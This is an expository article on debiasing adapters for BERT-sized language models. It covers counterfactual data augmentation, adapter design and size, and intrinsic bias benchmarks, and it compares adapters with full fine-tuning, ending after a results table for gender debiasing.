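# Debiasing adapters trained with masked language modelling, compared with full fine-tuning on downstream tasks

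## Language model bias, adapters and the training set-ups compared

A debiasing adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers insert into an already trained language model and train to weaken its social stereotypes, most often those about gender. The model's original weights, the numbers set by its first training, do not change. *Sustainable Modular Debiasing of Language Models* (Lauscher, Lüken and Glavaš, 2021) introduced the method under the name ADELE. Most of the direct experiments date from 2021 to 2024 and use BERT, which Google released in 2018, or models of similar size, with roughly 100 to 300 million weights. People usually train such a model further for one job before using it, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or rating how similar two sentences are. In practice, it matters whether the adapter's effect lasts through that further training and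 how the method compares with retraining every weight.

### How a stereotype gets into a model

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, train their model with masked language modelling (MLM). They select 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at random, and the model predicts each one from the words on both sides. A special blank symbol replaces 80% of the selected tokens, a random token replaces 10%, and the remaining 10% stay unchanged. They don't always use the blank symbol because it never appears in the text of later tasks, so a model trained only on blanks would be poorly prepared for those tasks.

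In the sentence "The doctor said that ___ was late", a masked language model assigns a probability for the blank to every token in its vocabulary, about 30,000 in BERT. If the original word was "he", the training loss is −log P(he), and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. The sentence doesn't determine the pronoun, so the model minimises its average loss by matching the frequencies in its training text. If the word is "he" in 80% of such sentences and "she" in the other 20%, a model that gives "he" probability p and "she" probability 1 − p has an average loss of −0.8 log p − 0.2 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.8. A model that gave each pronoun 0.5 would have a higher average loss, so training favours the skewed prediction.

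Lauscher and colleagues point out that in real text, male terms such as "man" or "son" appear near career terms such as "doctor" or "programmer" more often than female terms do. Which texts exist can add to this skew. *Selection Collider Bias in Large Language Models* (McMilin, 2022) uses birth dates as an example. People born in 1801 were about equally likely to be male or female, but those with a Wikipedia page are much more likely to be men. A model trained only on Wikipedia will therefore link early dates with male pronouns, even if no sentence on Wikipedia is prejudiced.

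The harm comes from applying such a link where the text doesn't specify gender. In McMilin's example "The doctor told the man that ___ would be on vacation next week", the pronoun most naturally refers to the doctor, whose gender is unknown. If the ending is changed to "would be at risk without the vaccination", the pronoun refers to the man, so "he" is correct. Debiasing should therefore remove the guess in the first sentence but preserve the inference in the second, rather than make "he" and "she" equally likely everywhere.

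### From the language model to the task

Developers usually apply BERT to a task through full fine-tuning. They copy the pretrained weights, add a small output layer for the task, and update every weight on labelled examples. As Devlin and colleagues describe it, each task gets its own complete model, but all the models start from the same pretrained weights. Each model therefore starts with any associations those weights hold.

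In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither, which is labelled "neutral". Lauscher and colleagues use pairs such as "The woman bought a car" and "The physician bought a car". The answer should be neutral, since the woman may or may not be the physician. A model that links doctors with men may instead call the pair a contradiction, and may call it an implication when "man" replaces "woman". The bias seen in the model's pronoun guesses in the blank-filling exercise can therefore also cause wrong answers about text without pronouns. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) builds a similar test for sentence similarity. "A man is walking" and "A woman is walking" should be equally close in meaning to "A nurse is walking", and any gap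 between the two ratings reflects an association between nursing and gender. The passing of bias from a pretrained model to a task model is called "bias transfer", which the survey *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still treats as an active research problem.

Bias can thus be measured in two places. Intrinsic bias is bias in the language model itself, before any task training. Downstream bias, which many papers call extrinsic, is bias in the output of a model trained for a task. In *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) use a simple intrinsic measure. They put 60 occupations into 51 sentence frames much like the doctor example and record the probabilities of "he" and "she" in the blank. For each occupation, they average log₂(P(he)/P(she)) over the frames and take the absolute value,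 so that a bias towards "he" for engineers cannot cancel a bias towards "she" for nurses. They then average over occupations. Zero means that the two pronouns are equally likely. The smaller of the two original BERT models scores 1.27, which corresponds to one pronoun being about 2.4 times as probable as the other.

It would be convenient if a low intrinsic score guaranteed a fair task model. The evidence is against it:

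- *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) compared a widely used test of word associations with two measures of fairness in applications, and found positive correlations only in very restricted settings.
- *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (2022) extended the question to 19 pretrained models, BERT and GPT-2 among them, and again found poor correlation.
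- *Debiasing isn't enough!* (2022) looked at masked language models in particular. Its downstream measures included inference and sentence similarity, the two tasks that matter most for debiasing adapters, and the correlations were weak and inconsistent.

Training on a downstream task introduces new data with its own stereotypes, which a test of the language model before that training cannot detect. An improved intrinsic score is useful evidence that a debiasing adapter works, but researchers still need to measure bias in the task model.

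Task accuracy cannot replace that measurement. Webster and colleagues trained two sizes of ALBERT, a compact variant of BERT, to work out which person a pronoun refers to. The two models were equally accurate, but the correlation between a model's tendency to link "she" with a profession and the actual share of women in that profession was 0.28 for one and 0.50 for the other.

### The problem adapters were meant to solve

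The obvious remedy is to continue training the language model on balanced text, for instance by pairing each sentence about a doctor and "he" with a copy that uses "she". *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) argues for "upstream" debiasing, done once before anyone trains the model for a task, because most people who fine-tune a model have neither the data nor the expertise to debias it themselves and would benefit from a starting point that needs no further treatment. The adapter work has the same aim but uses masked language modelling, which needs no labels, whereas that paper debiased its upstream models during training on labelled tasks.

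Lauscher and colleagues report that, until 2021, debiasing methods of this sort changed all of the model's weights. One of their objections was the amount of computation required, although they concede that it is still manageable for BERT and becomes prohibitive only for much larger models. Another was that each kind of bias needs its own training run. For example, Webster and colleagues built counterfactual text into BERT's pretraining to produce a model debiased for gender, and a version for race or religion would mean pretraining again.

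The remaining objection is that the model may forget useful things. Fatemi, Xing and colleagues (2021) report evidence of this in *Improving Gender Fairness of Pre-Trained Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*. They updated all the weights of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that had learned from 160 gigabytes of text, on 6.1 gigabytes of gender-balanced sentences about professions. They then fine-tuned it on eight standard language-understanding tasks. Its average score was 80.2, against 86.5 for the original model. The drop varied widely between tasks. The score fell from 64.1 to 38.9 on a test of grammatical judgement, but by only half a point on a large inference dataset, probably because plentiful task data can make up for what the model has lost.

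By contrast, Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, examined five methods, including further training on gender-swapped text, and found little effect on language-understanding tasks, although the models often became worse at predicting text. Forgetting is best regarded as a possible result of full retraining, with the risk depending on the model, the balanced text and the task.

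Adapters address all three objections by freezing the base model, that is, by leaving its weights out of the update. An adapter is a small two-layer network inside each layer of the model, which compresses the signal passing through, expands it again and adds the result back. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, developed this design for ordinary tasks, with no thought of bias. Their concern was that full fine-tuning for N tasks leaves the developer with N complete models to store, where adapters need one shared model and N small additions. The notation in *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for such methods, makes the difference plain. Call the pretrained weights Θ, the adapter's weights Φ, the data D and the loss L. Adapter training solves

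min over Φ of L(D; Θ, Φ),

with Θ held constant. Full fine-tuning lets Θ vary as well.

When an adapter is used to reduce bias, the correction is stored only in the adapter's parameters, Φ. Training it requires fewer updates, a second adapter can handle a second kind of bias, and removing the adapter restores the original model exactly. In *Modular Deep Learning*, a survey of systems made of separable parts, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that if distinct functions have their own modules, training one is less likely to disturb another. *Parameter-efficient Modularised Bias Mitigation via AdapterFusion* (2023) uses one adapter for the task and a separate one for each protected attribute, such as gender, so that debiasing can be switched on or off.

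Freezing keeps the original weights unchanged, but the adapter alters the signal in every layer. The combined model can still perform worse than the original at things the original did well, and only testing can show whether it does.

### Two meanings of "compared with full fine-tuning"

A debiased task model goes through two rounds of training after pretraining. In the debiasing round, it learns to predict masked words in balanced text. In the task round, it learns from labelled examples. Each round can update all the weights or only an adapter, so a claim that adapters do better or worse than full fine-tuning is ambiguous unless it specifies the round.

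In *An Empirical Analysis of Parameter-Efficient Methods for Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models*, Xie and Lukasiewicz (2023) compare adapters with full fine-tuning at the debiasing stage. They add swapped sentences to Wikipedia text (for "He is a doctor" they add "She is a doctor") and train either the whole model or only a small set of added weights on it. Because the text and the loss are the same in both cases, this is a fair test of whether training an adapter can correct bias as well as training the whole model. The comparison does not show what happens when the debiased model is then trained for a task.

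The paper does include a task experiment, on working out whom a pronoun refers to. Xie and Lukasiewicz start from the original model rather than a debiased one, and train either all its weights or an adapter directly on the task. The experiment therefore compares two ways of learning a task, and does not test whether the effect of earlier debiasing would last through that training.

In both set-ups, training on the downstream task starts from a model that already contains a trained debiasing adapter. The developer can then update all the weights, as with any other BERT model, or freeze the existing weights and train a second adapter, called a task adapter, on the labelled examples. This choice explains most of the disagreement about whether debiasing lasts.

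### Five ways to train for the task

The evidence on downstream task training comes from five set-ups, which differ in what the model contains and which parts of it the training can change. All five need a new output layer for the task.

| Set-up | Debiasing adapter | Base model during task training | Task adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Trained | None |
| B | Inserted, then trained on the task | Trained | None |
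| C | Inserted and frozen | Trained | None |
| D | Inserted and frozen | Frozen | New and trained |
| E | None | Frozen | New and trained |

Set-up A, the baseline, is ordinary full fine-tuning. In set-up B, a developer downloads a model containing a debiasing adapter and fine-tunes it in the usual way. Task training may then undo the debiasing because nothing in B protects it. Lauscher and colleagues named this effect fairness forgetting.

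C freezes the debiasing adapter but lets task training change the base model. The adapter learned to correct the signals of the original base, so if the base changes, it applies the old correction to new signals. Whether that still helps has to be tested. Comparing B with C would show how much of any loss of debiasing comes from overwriting the adapter. D avoids both problems by freezing the debiasing adapter and the base, and training only the task adapter.

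Lauscher and colleagues ran A, B and D. They fine-tuned all the weights in their main experiments and used D in a final one to counter forgetting. *MAFIA* (2024), a later paper on combining adapters for several kinds of bias, uses D throughout and describes this as a departure from the earlier work's full fine-tuning.

D, the proposed method, differs from A, the standard one, in two ways. It contains a debiasing adapter, and it learns the task through a small add-on to a frozen model. Any improvement over A may therefore not come from the debiasing adapter, because the second change could alter bias by itself. With few weights to train, the model might pick up fewer of the stereotypes in the task data. It might also fit the task less closely and predict "neutral" more often, which would raise its score on an inference test where neutral is always right, even if its gender bias were unchanged.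 Freezing the base model could equally make bias worse, because the base keeps every stereotype from its pretraining.

E settles the matter. It has the task adapter and the frozen base but no debiasing adapter, so it differs from D only in the component under test. If bias(X) stands for the downstream bias measured under set-up X, then

bias(A) − bias(D) = [bias(A) − bias(E)] + [bias(E) − bias(D)].

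The first bracket is the effect of changing how the model learns the task, and the second is the effect of the debiasing adapter. Suppose that bias falls from 10 points in A to 4 in D. If E scores 10, the debiasing adapter accounts for the whole improvement. If E scores 5, it accounts for one of the six points, and a developer could get the other five without debiasing. Readers cannot distinguish these cases if a study reports only A and D.

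Even E is not a perfect control, because the debiasing adapter in D was trained on a great deal of extra text, and some of its effect might come from that training rather than from the swapped words. Comparing it with an adapter trained on the same text without the swaps would separate the two effects.

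## How a debiasing adapter is built and trained

ADELE combines an adapter design from work on ordinary language tasks with counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), which adds copies of sentences with words for one social group replaced by words for another. Lauscher and colleagues chose CDA because earlier work had found it reliable and it requires no change to the model's architecture or training procedure. One could also train an adapter with other debiasing methods, such as adding a fairness term to the loss or, as in some later work, using labels of protected attributes.

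### Inside the adapter

BERT represents each token as a vector, which in the smaller version, BERT Base, is a list of 768 numbers. The vector passes through 12 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from the other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector on its own. Lauscher and colleagues place one adapter in each layer, after the feed-forward part. It computes

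Adapter(h, r) = U · g(D · h) + r.

Here r is the output of the feed-forward part, and h is the vector after the normalisation step that follows, which rescales its numbers. The matrix D, with 48 rows and 768 columns, compresses h to 48 numbers. The function g transforms each number separately, for example by setting negative values to zero. The matrix U, with 768 rows and 48 columns, expands the result back to 768 numbers, which the adapter adds to r.

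The inner width, here 48, is called the bottleneck size. It limits what the adapter can change, because the correction in a given layer is always a weighted sum of the same 48 vectors, the columns of U. The weights depend on the token and its context, so the adapter can change the vector for "doctor" in one sentence and barely change it in another.

Adding r back matters most at the start of training. If D and U start with values close to zero, the first term almost vanishes and the adapter passes r on nearly unchanged, so the model initially behaves like the original BERT. Houlsby and colleagues, who introduced this initialization for adapters in language models, found that training could fail if the initial weights were too far from zero.

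Their design also differs from ADELE's in putting two adapters in each layer, one after the attention part and one after the feed-forward part, and in retraining the weights of the normalisation steps. ADELE uses a later design with a single adapter per layer, which needs about half as many weights for the same bottleneck size. Lauscher and colleagues cite slightly better results for the single-adapter design on a wide range of ordinary language tasks, but these results don't establish which design is better for debiasing.

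### Counting the weights

Each ADELE adapter has two matrices of 768 × 48 numbers, and BERT Base has 12 layers. The total is

12 × 2 × 768 × 48 = 884,736 weights,

or about 0.8% of BERT Base's 109.5 million. The count leaves out bias terms, constants that a network adds after each matrix multiplication (they have nothing to do with social bias). Those would add fewer than 10,000.

Papers give adapter size as either the bottleneck size or the reduction factor (the model's width divided by the bottleneck size), and the two are easy to confuse. ADELE has a bottleneck size of 48, so its reduction factor is 768/48 = 16. Xie and Lukasiewicz use a reduction factor of 48 for gender, so their bottleneck size is 16. With bias terms, their adapters have 12 × (2 × 768 × 16 + 768 + 16) = 304,320 weights, about a third as many as ADELE's. They found this size too small for race and religion and tried much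 wider adapters. The table shows their final sizes for BERT, with the weight counts for race and religion calculated with the same formula.

| Adapters for BERT Base | Reduction factor | Bottleneck size | Weights trained | Share of BERT Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lauscher and colleagues, gender | 16 | 48 | 884,736 | 0.8% |
| Xie and Lukasiewicz, gender | 48 | 16 | 304,320 | 0.3% |
| Xie and Lukasiewicz, race | 4 | 192 | 3,550,464 | 3.2% |
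| Xie and Lukasiewicz, religion | 2 | 384 | 7,091,712 | 6.5% |

The reduction factor understates the saving in trained weights, although Lauscher and colleagues describe it as the factor by which adapters are more parameter-efficient than full fine-tuning. For ADELE it is 16, but BERT Base has about 124 times as many weights as the adapters. The gap arises because the attention and feed-forward parts of each BERT layer together hold about twelve times as many weights as a 768 × 768 matrix, and the model also stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary.

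### Balancing the text

CDA starts with a collection of sentences, S, and a list of word pairs such as "man" and "woman" or "actor" and "actress". A program copies each sentence that contains a listed word and replaces every listed word in the copy with its partner. The copies form a second collection, S′. Lauscher and colleagues train on both collections, S ∪ S′. They adopt this version, known as two-sided CDA, from Webster and colleagues.

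Suppose that S contains 100 sentences of the form "The doctor said that ___ was late", 80 with "he" and 20 with "she". Swapping turns the 80 into "she" sentences and the 20 into "he" sentences. The combined text has 80 + 20 = 100 sentences with "he" and 20 + 80 = 100 with "she". With p again the probability of "he", the model's average loss is now

−0.5 log p − 0.5 log(1 − p),

which is lowest at p = 0.5 instead of 0.8.

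CDA can preserve legitimate inferences about gender because the program swaps all the listed words in a sentence together. In "The doctor told the man that he would be at risk without the vaccination", the pronoun refers to the man. The copy reads "The doctor told the woman that she would be at risk without the vaccination", so "man" still goes with "he" and "woman" with "she". If the sentence instead ends with "would be on vacation", the pronoun refers to the doctor. Suppose this pronoun is "he" in 80 of 100 such sentences about a man and in 80 of 100 about a woman. After swapping, the sentences about a man consist of 80 originals with "he", 20 originals with "she", 20 copies with "he" and 80 copies with "she". Each pronoun now appears 100 times, so in this idealised case CDA removes the stereotyped guess that the doctor is male and keeps the valid inference in the first example.

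Other versions of CDA produce different balances. *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-sided version that trains only on the swapped copies. In the doctor example, these contain 20 sentences with "he" and 80 with "she", so the lowest loss is at p = 0.2, a stereotype in the opposite direction. The one-sided version can still help a model that starts with a strong bias, but training has to stop at the right moment. Counterfactual data substitution randomly swaps gendered words in the original sentences instead of adding copies. With a swap probability of one half, it would turn the 100 sentences into about 50 of each kind and leave the amount of text unchanged.

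*RedditBias* (2021), which is about a conversational model, uses a narrower method. It duplicates only sentences that express a stereotype, and in each copy replaces the term for the minority group with one for the dominant group. For example, "that Muslim is dangerous" is copied as "that Christian is dangerous". CDA balances the text by linking danger with both groups, so the model learns to treat them alike, which is different from learning that the statement is unfair.

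### Training on the balanced text

As in any adapter training, only the adapter weights Φ change, while BERT's weights Θ stay frozen. The objective is

min over Φ of L(S ∪ S′; Θ, Φ),

where L is the masked language modelling loss. At each step, the model predicts the hidden tokens, and the training program works out how a small change in each adapter weight would alter the loss. It then adjusts D and U in every layer. The loss has no term for fairness. The pressure towards equal treatment comes entirely from the text.

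When the training program hides the pronoun in a sentence about a doctor, the model has to predict "he" and "she" equally often. When it hides the occupation in "She is a ___", the model has to make "doctor" as likely as it would be after "He is a ___". Most of the hidden tokens are neither pronouns nor stereotyped words, so the adapter is also continually trained to predict ordinary text.

Lauscher and colleagues take their text from English Wikipedia and a collection of books, the same kinds of text BERT was trained on. They keep a random third of it because adapters have few weights to train. Most of their 193 word pairs come from an existing list of gendered words, to which they add "his" and "her", "himself" and "herself", and "male" and "female". The final corpus has 105,306,803 sentences. They hide 15% of the tokens, as in BERT's original training, and go through the corpus twice in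 batches of 16 sentences, for about 13 million updates.

They train the adapter on the original sentences first and the swapped ones afterwards. In the doctor example, "he" and "she" are evenly split across the whole corpus, but the original part contains 80% "he" and the swapped part 80% "she". Recent updates tend to affect a model more than old ones, so ending on swapped text could make the model favour "she". *Fair and Argumentative Language Modeling for Computational Argumentation* (Holtermann, Lauscher and Ponzetto, 2022) avoids this risk by placing each swapped copy directly after its original. Its adapters address prejudice against Muslims and queer people, in models that had also been trained on online debates.

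Researchers also differ on whether to keep sentences that contain no listed word. Xie and Lukasiewicz discard them, which shrinks the corpus and focuses training on the listed words. Holtermann and colleagues train one version with them and one without. Keeping these sentences preserves more of the original mix of topics, but many updates then have little to do with the target bias.

Training also requires a learning rate, which determines the size of each update. Xie and Lukasiewicz try seven rates and keep the one with the lowest loss on balanced sentences held back from training. They consider this loss a reasonable stand-in for both low bias and good language prediction. This avoids tuning the adapter on the bias tests they later use to judge it. For gender, they selected 0.0005 for adapters and 0.00005 for full fine-tuning. ADELE's rate is 0.00003. Two studies that report "adapter debiasing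 on BERT" may therefore differ in adapter size, training text and learning rate, any of which could affect the result.

Training also varies with the software used. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package that includes ADELE and other debiasing methods. Its ADELE example trains the adapter on gender-swapped film reviews labelled as positive or negative, so the adapter learns a task and a gender balance at the same time. A developer who wants a debiasing adapter that can be reused across tasks has to replace this step with masked language modelling on unlabelled text.

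### More than two groups

With two groups, each word has one possible replacement. Religion and race usually involve more than two groups, and replacing each word at random then causes mistakes. Xie and Lukasiewicz use lists of triples for Judaism, Christianity and Islam, such as "rabbi, priest, imam" and "synagogue, church, mosque". In the sentence "The rabbi left the synagogue and met a priest", random replacement could change "rabbi" to "imam" but "synagogue" to "church".

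A program that chose each replacement independently might change two Jewish words in a sentence into one Muslim word and one Christian word, producing "The imam left the church". Xie and Lukasiewicz use the term "consistency" for the requirement that rules this out. The program might also turn a meeting between a rabbi and a priest into a meeting between two imams, an error they call a "collision".

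Their algorithm avoids both errors by assigning replacements to groups instead of words:

1. Count the groups that the sentence mentions. Call this number n, out of N groups in total.
2. List every way to assign n different groups to those positions. There are N!/(N − n)! of them, including the original arrangement.
3. Leave out the original arrangement and choose S of the others at random.
4. For each choice, replace all the words of each group at once, and add the new sentence to the corpus together with the original.

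The example mentions two of three groups, so there are 3!/1! = 6 arrangements, including the original, which leaves five alternatives. One is "The imam left the mosque and met a priest." Another, which swaps the two religions, is "The priest left the church and met a rabbi." Xie and Lukasiewicz set S to 2 for both race and religion.

A sentence that mentions only one group has two alternatives. The algorithm takes both, which balances the three groups exactly. A sentence that mentions two groups has five alternatives, and the algorithm takes two of them, so each alternative appears on average 0.4 times for every original. This weakens patterns that depend on which group does what to which other group, but doesn't remove them. Setting S to 5 would balance these sentences too, but would produce more text.

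### Generating the word pairs

Most of these lists were written by hand, and those for race and religion are short. Xie and Lukasiewicz use six triples for each. *MAFIA* uses a language model to propose the pairs, aiming to cover more identities, including non-binary genders and groups outside the United States.

The researchers first hand-picked properties such as "ethnic group", "sex or gender" and "religion or worldview" from Wikidata, a free database of facts, and collected the English terms connected with them. They then asked text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, for one counterpart to each term, because pairing every term with every other would have produced an unmanageable and noisy list. In an example from *MAFIA*, the prompt lists known pairs, such as "Black" and "White", and ends with "Persians", for which the model returned "Arabs".

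Many answers were unsuitable, so the researchers kept only pairs in which both words occur at least once per million words in a large collection of books. For gender they lowered the threshold to 0.01 per million, which let in rarer identity terms. This left 68 pairs for gender, 156 for race and 86 for religion, compared with 57, 7 and 6 in an earlier set. They also made a list for professions. The calls to the OpenAI model cost less than $10 in total.

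The published lists contain many usable pairs, including "he" and "she", "Hindu" and "Muslim", "Catholic" and "Protestant", and "Bible" and "Torah". They also contain obvious errors:

| List | Faulty pairs | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | gender-fluid, gender-fluid | The swap changes nothing |
| Race | knife, spoon; Blood, sweat; Burgundy, pink | The words don't refer to groups of people in ordinary text |
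| Religion | sea, desert; criminal, innocent | The words have no specific link to a religion |
| Profession | scientist, scientistess; philosopher, philosopheress | The second word is not normal English |

Some of the errors have visible causes. "Burgundy" is a region and the name of a historical people, but the model evidently treated it as a colour. The race list also pairs "Stoors", a kind of hobbit in Tolkien's novels, with "asian". For professions, the researchers gave the model gender pairs as examples, which probably explains why it produced made-up feminine forms such as "scientistess". That word is very unlikely to occur once per million words, so the frequency filter cannot have worked as described on the whole list.

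If the program uses a bad pair, such as replacing "knife" with "spoon" in every copy, it trains the adapter to treat the two as interchangeable, and the adapter has only a few hundred thousand weights to store everything it learns. Even sensible pairs can cause problems together. On the race list, "Hindu", "Sikh" and "Jew" are all paired with "Muslim", so a simple lookup would turn a sentence about Hindus and Sikhs into one about Muslims and Muslims. Xie and Lukasiewicz designed their algorithm to prevent this collision. More than 20 terms, from "Irish" to "Māori", are paired with "asian", so the swapped text contains that word far more often than a balanced set would.

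A larger list is therefore not necessarily better. A person could read all 310 pairs for gender, race and religion in an hour, and checking them by hand would have removed most of these errors.

### What word swapping cannot reach

CDA affects a stereotype only if the sentence contains a listed word. "Maria is a nurse" contains no word from the usual pairs, so the program makes no copy of it. Surnames, neighbourhoods and clothing can also point to a group without naming it.

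Webster and colleagues measured this limit in the larger BERT model, which they trained from scratch with CDA. In their test, the model completes sentences about a person, and they count the completions it produces significantly more often for one gender. When the sentences described the person with a gendered noun such as "poetess", CDA reduced the average count per sentence frame from 1.0 to 0.1. When the sentences used a first name, the count fell only from 3.4 to 3.1. Increasing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and needs no word list, reduced the count for names to 0.7, but it also reduced accuracy on some tasks. Lauscher and colleagues, however, found that ADELE did narrow the gap between male and female names on a modified version of the test. Some researchers add first names to the swap list, which requires deciding which names to treat as equivalents.

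Words with several meanings cause a different problem. Xie and Lukasiewicz attribute the weaker results for race and religion partly to short word lists that contain ambiguous words. Their race list includes "black" and "white", so a simple program will also change sentences about cars and chess pieces. The gender list pairs "dude" with "chick", which is a poor replacement when "chick" means a young bird. The pronoun "her" is also ambiguous, because it corresponds to "him" in "I saw her" but to "his" in "her book". A program that doesn't analyse the sentence will get one of them wrong. The sample list in *FairLangProc* pairs "his" with "hers", which turns "his book" into "hers book".

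Swapping gender words can produce grammatical sentences that people would be unlikely to write. "She gave birth in March" becomes "He gave birth in March", and a sentence about a medieval bishop becomes historically false. Parihar and colleagues argue that such copies differ from the model's original training text and make it worse at predicting language. After swapping the gender words, they have a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, rewrite each sentence with more context. They then discard the copies for which the smaller model is most uncertain about the meaning, for example the worst 30%. To estimate this uncertainty, they generate several rewrites of a sentence, group those with the same meaning, and measure how uncertain the smaller model is between the groups. They report less bias than with plain swapping and no loss in language prediction. Their method changes only the training text,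 so it could in principle be used to train an adapter too. However, the larger model may add its own stereotypes along with the context, and the uncertainty check would not necessarily catch them.

The hardest cases are identities without an obvious counterpart. Lauscher and colleagues acknowledge that ADELE treats gender as binary, and Xie and Lukasiewicz note that their lists leave out non-binary people. An adapter has no balanced examples to learn from for a group that isn't on the list. Holtermann and colleagues found that adding queer identities is not simple either. They sorted the terms into sexual identity, gender identity and biological sex before pairing them, and where a term had several possible opposites, their program chose one at random. "Gay" and "straight" make a reasonable pair, though "straight" has many other uses. Another of their pairs, "androgyne" and "unisexual", are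 not words people normally use as opposites. Writers also rarely mention that someone is heterosexual or cisgender, because readers tend to assume it, so most sentences about heterosexual or cisgender people contain no word for the program to swap.

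## Tests of the debiased language model before any task training

After training a debiasing adapter, researchers usually test the language model before training it for a task. These intrinsic tests need no labelled task data and show the adapter's immediate effect. Researchers can also use them to compare the adapter directly with full fine-tuning for debiasing.

### Templates and word lists

Lauscher and colleagues use three intrinsic tests for ADELE. The Bias Evaluation Corpus with Professions (BEC-Pro) has 2,700 pairs of short sentences on the pattern of "The boy is a mechanic" and "The girl is a mechanic". It measures how much the profession changes the probability of the gendered word. The model predicts "boy" once with "mechanic" visible and once with both words hidden:

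association(boy, mechanic) = log [P(boy, "mechanic" visible) / P(boy, "mechanic" hidden)].

The bias score for the pair is the association for "boy" minus the association for "girl". Dividing by the second probability removes any general preference for male words, so the score reflects only the profession's effect.

The original BERT averages 1.33. With natural logarithms, this means revealing the profession typically raises the probability of the male word 3.8 times as much as that of the female word. ADELE lowers the average to 0.39, a factor of about 1.5, and raises the share of pairs that score below 0.7 from 37% to 85%. Unlike the measure Hossain and colleagues use, this average keeps the sign of each score, so biases towards men and towards women can cancel out.

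BEC-Pro is also close to what the adapter learned in training, since its gendered words include "bride" and "groom", a pair on ADELE's swap list. DisCo, the sentence-completion test by Webster and colleagues, is more demanding because it can use first names, which word swapping doesn't change. Lauscher and colleagues put 92 pairs of common names, such as Liam and Olivia, into templates such as "___ studied ___ at college". The name goes in the first blank, the model fills the second, and they keep every completion with a probability above 0.1. They add up the differences between the two names' probabilities and divide by the average total probability of the completions. The result is 0 if the name makes no difference and close to 2 if the two names have no completions in common. ADELE reduces it from 0.51 to 0.31 and raises the average share of completions that both names have in common from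 81% to 89%. The adapter's effect therefore extends at least partly to words outside the swap list.

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares the vectors inside the model instead of its predictions. For each gendered word t, such as "man" or "girl", it computes

s(t) = average similarity to science words − average similarity to art words,

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The effect size is the mean of s for male words minus the mean for female words, divided by the standard deviation over all the gendered words. A positive value means that male words are closer to science.

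On this test, the original BERT has an effect size of 0.79, which is not statistically significant. With the ADELE adapter it is −0.98, which is significant, so female words are now closer to science and the imbalance is larger than before. Lauscher and colleagues attribute the reversal to the weakness of the original bias, but the reversal does not fit their conclusion that ADELE reduces bias "across the board". With the adapter, vectors from BERT's lower layers are close to neutral, while those from the higher layers show the reversal. The adapter learned from the swapped sentences last, which may have contributed, but no experiment has tested this.

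Lauscher and colleagues compare ADELE with the two Zari models from Webster and colleagues, one debiased with swapped text and the other with increased dropout.

| Model | Weights | BEC-Pro average | DisCo difference | WEAT effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base | 110 million | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
| Zari, swapped text | 336 million | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Zari, dropout | 336 million | 1.20 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
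| BERT Base with ADELE | 111 million | 0.39 | 0.31 | −0.98 |

ADELE is clearly better on BEC-Pro and DisCo, but the table does not show that adapters debias better than full fine-tuning. The Zari models use BERT Large, which has three times as many weights as ADELE's BERT Base, and were trained differently. The comparison also lacks an ordinary BERT Large, so readers cannot tell how much debiasing reduced the bias of either Zari model. A fair test would train every weight of BERT Base on ADELE's corpus.

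### Choosing between a stereotype and its opposite

Most later studies use two other benchmarks, both written by crowdworkers. In StereoSet, the model fills a blank such as "Our housekeeper is ___". One option is a stereotype ("Mexican"), one goes against it ("American"), and one is meaningless ("banana"). The stereotype score is the percentage of items for which the model gives the stereotype a higher probability than the option that goes against it, and a score of 50 is supposed to be ideal.

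CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "People who live in trailers are alcoholics" and "People who live in mansions are alcoholics". Its score is again the percentage of pairs for which the model rates the stereotypical sentence as more likely.

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs originally scored different words. StereoSet compares the probabilities of the words that differ between two sentences. As *Debiasing isn't enough!* points out, a word like "John" may get a high probability simply because it is common. CrowS-Pairs was meant to avoid this by scoring the words that the sentences share. But Meade and colleagues switched to scoring the differing words in CrowS-Pairs too, because of doubts about the original method's reliability. Xie and Lukasiewicz follow them, and *MAFIA* also scores the differing words. Word frequency can therefore affect their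 CrowS-Pairs results, as it can with StereoSet.

A model can also reach 50 by getting worse. If it chose at random, it would prefer the stereotype half the time and get a perfect score, despite being useless. StereoSet's meaningless options guard against this. The language modelling score is the percentage of items for which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one, and should be as high as possible. StereoSet's creators also proposed a combined score. If L is the language modelling score and S the stereotype score, it is

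L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50.

A model with L = 100 and S = 50 scores 100. The combined score falls if the model becomes more biased in either direction or worse at telling sense from nonsense.

### Adapters and full fine-tuning on the same text

Xie and Lukasiewicz compare adapters with full fine-tuning on the same balanced text, which the ADELE experiments do not do. They train BERT Base for two epochs with each method, using five random seeds. The table gives averages, with standard deviations over the five runs for the two bias scores. The combined scores are calculated from the StereoSet and language modelling figures.

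| BERT Base, gender | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet | Language modelling score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.25 | 60.28 | 84.17 | 66.9 |
| Full fine-tuning for debiasing | 56.11 ± 2.15 | 56.43 ± 0.72 | 84.22 | 73.4 |
| Debiasing adapter | 51.68 ± 0.52 | 56.04 ± 0.43 | 84.97 | 74.7 |

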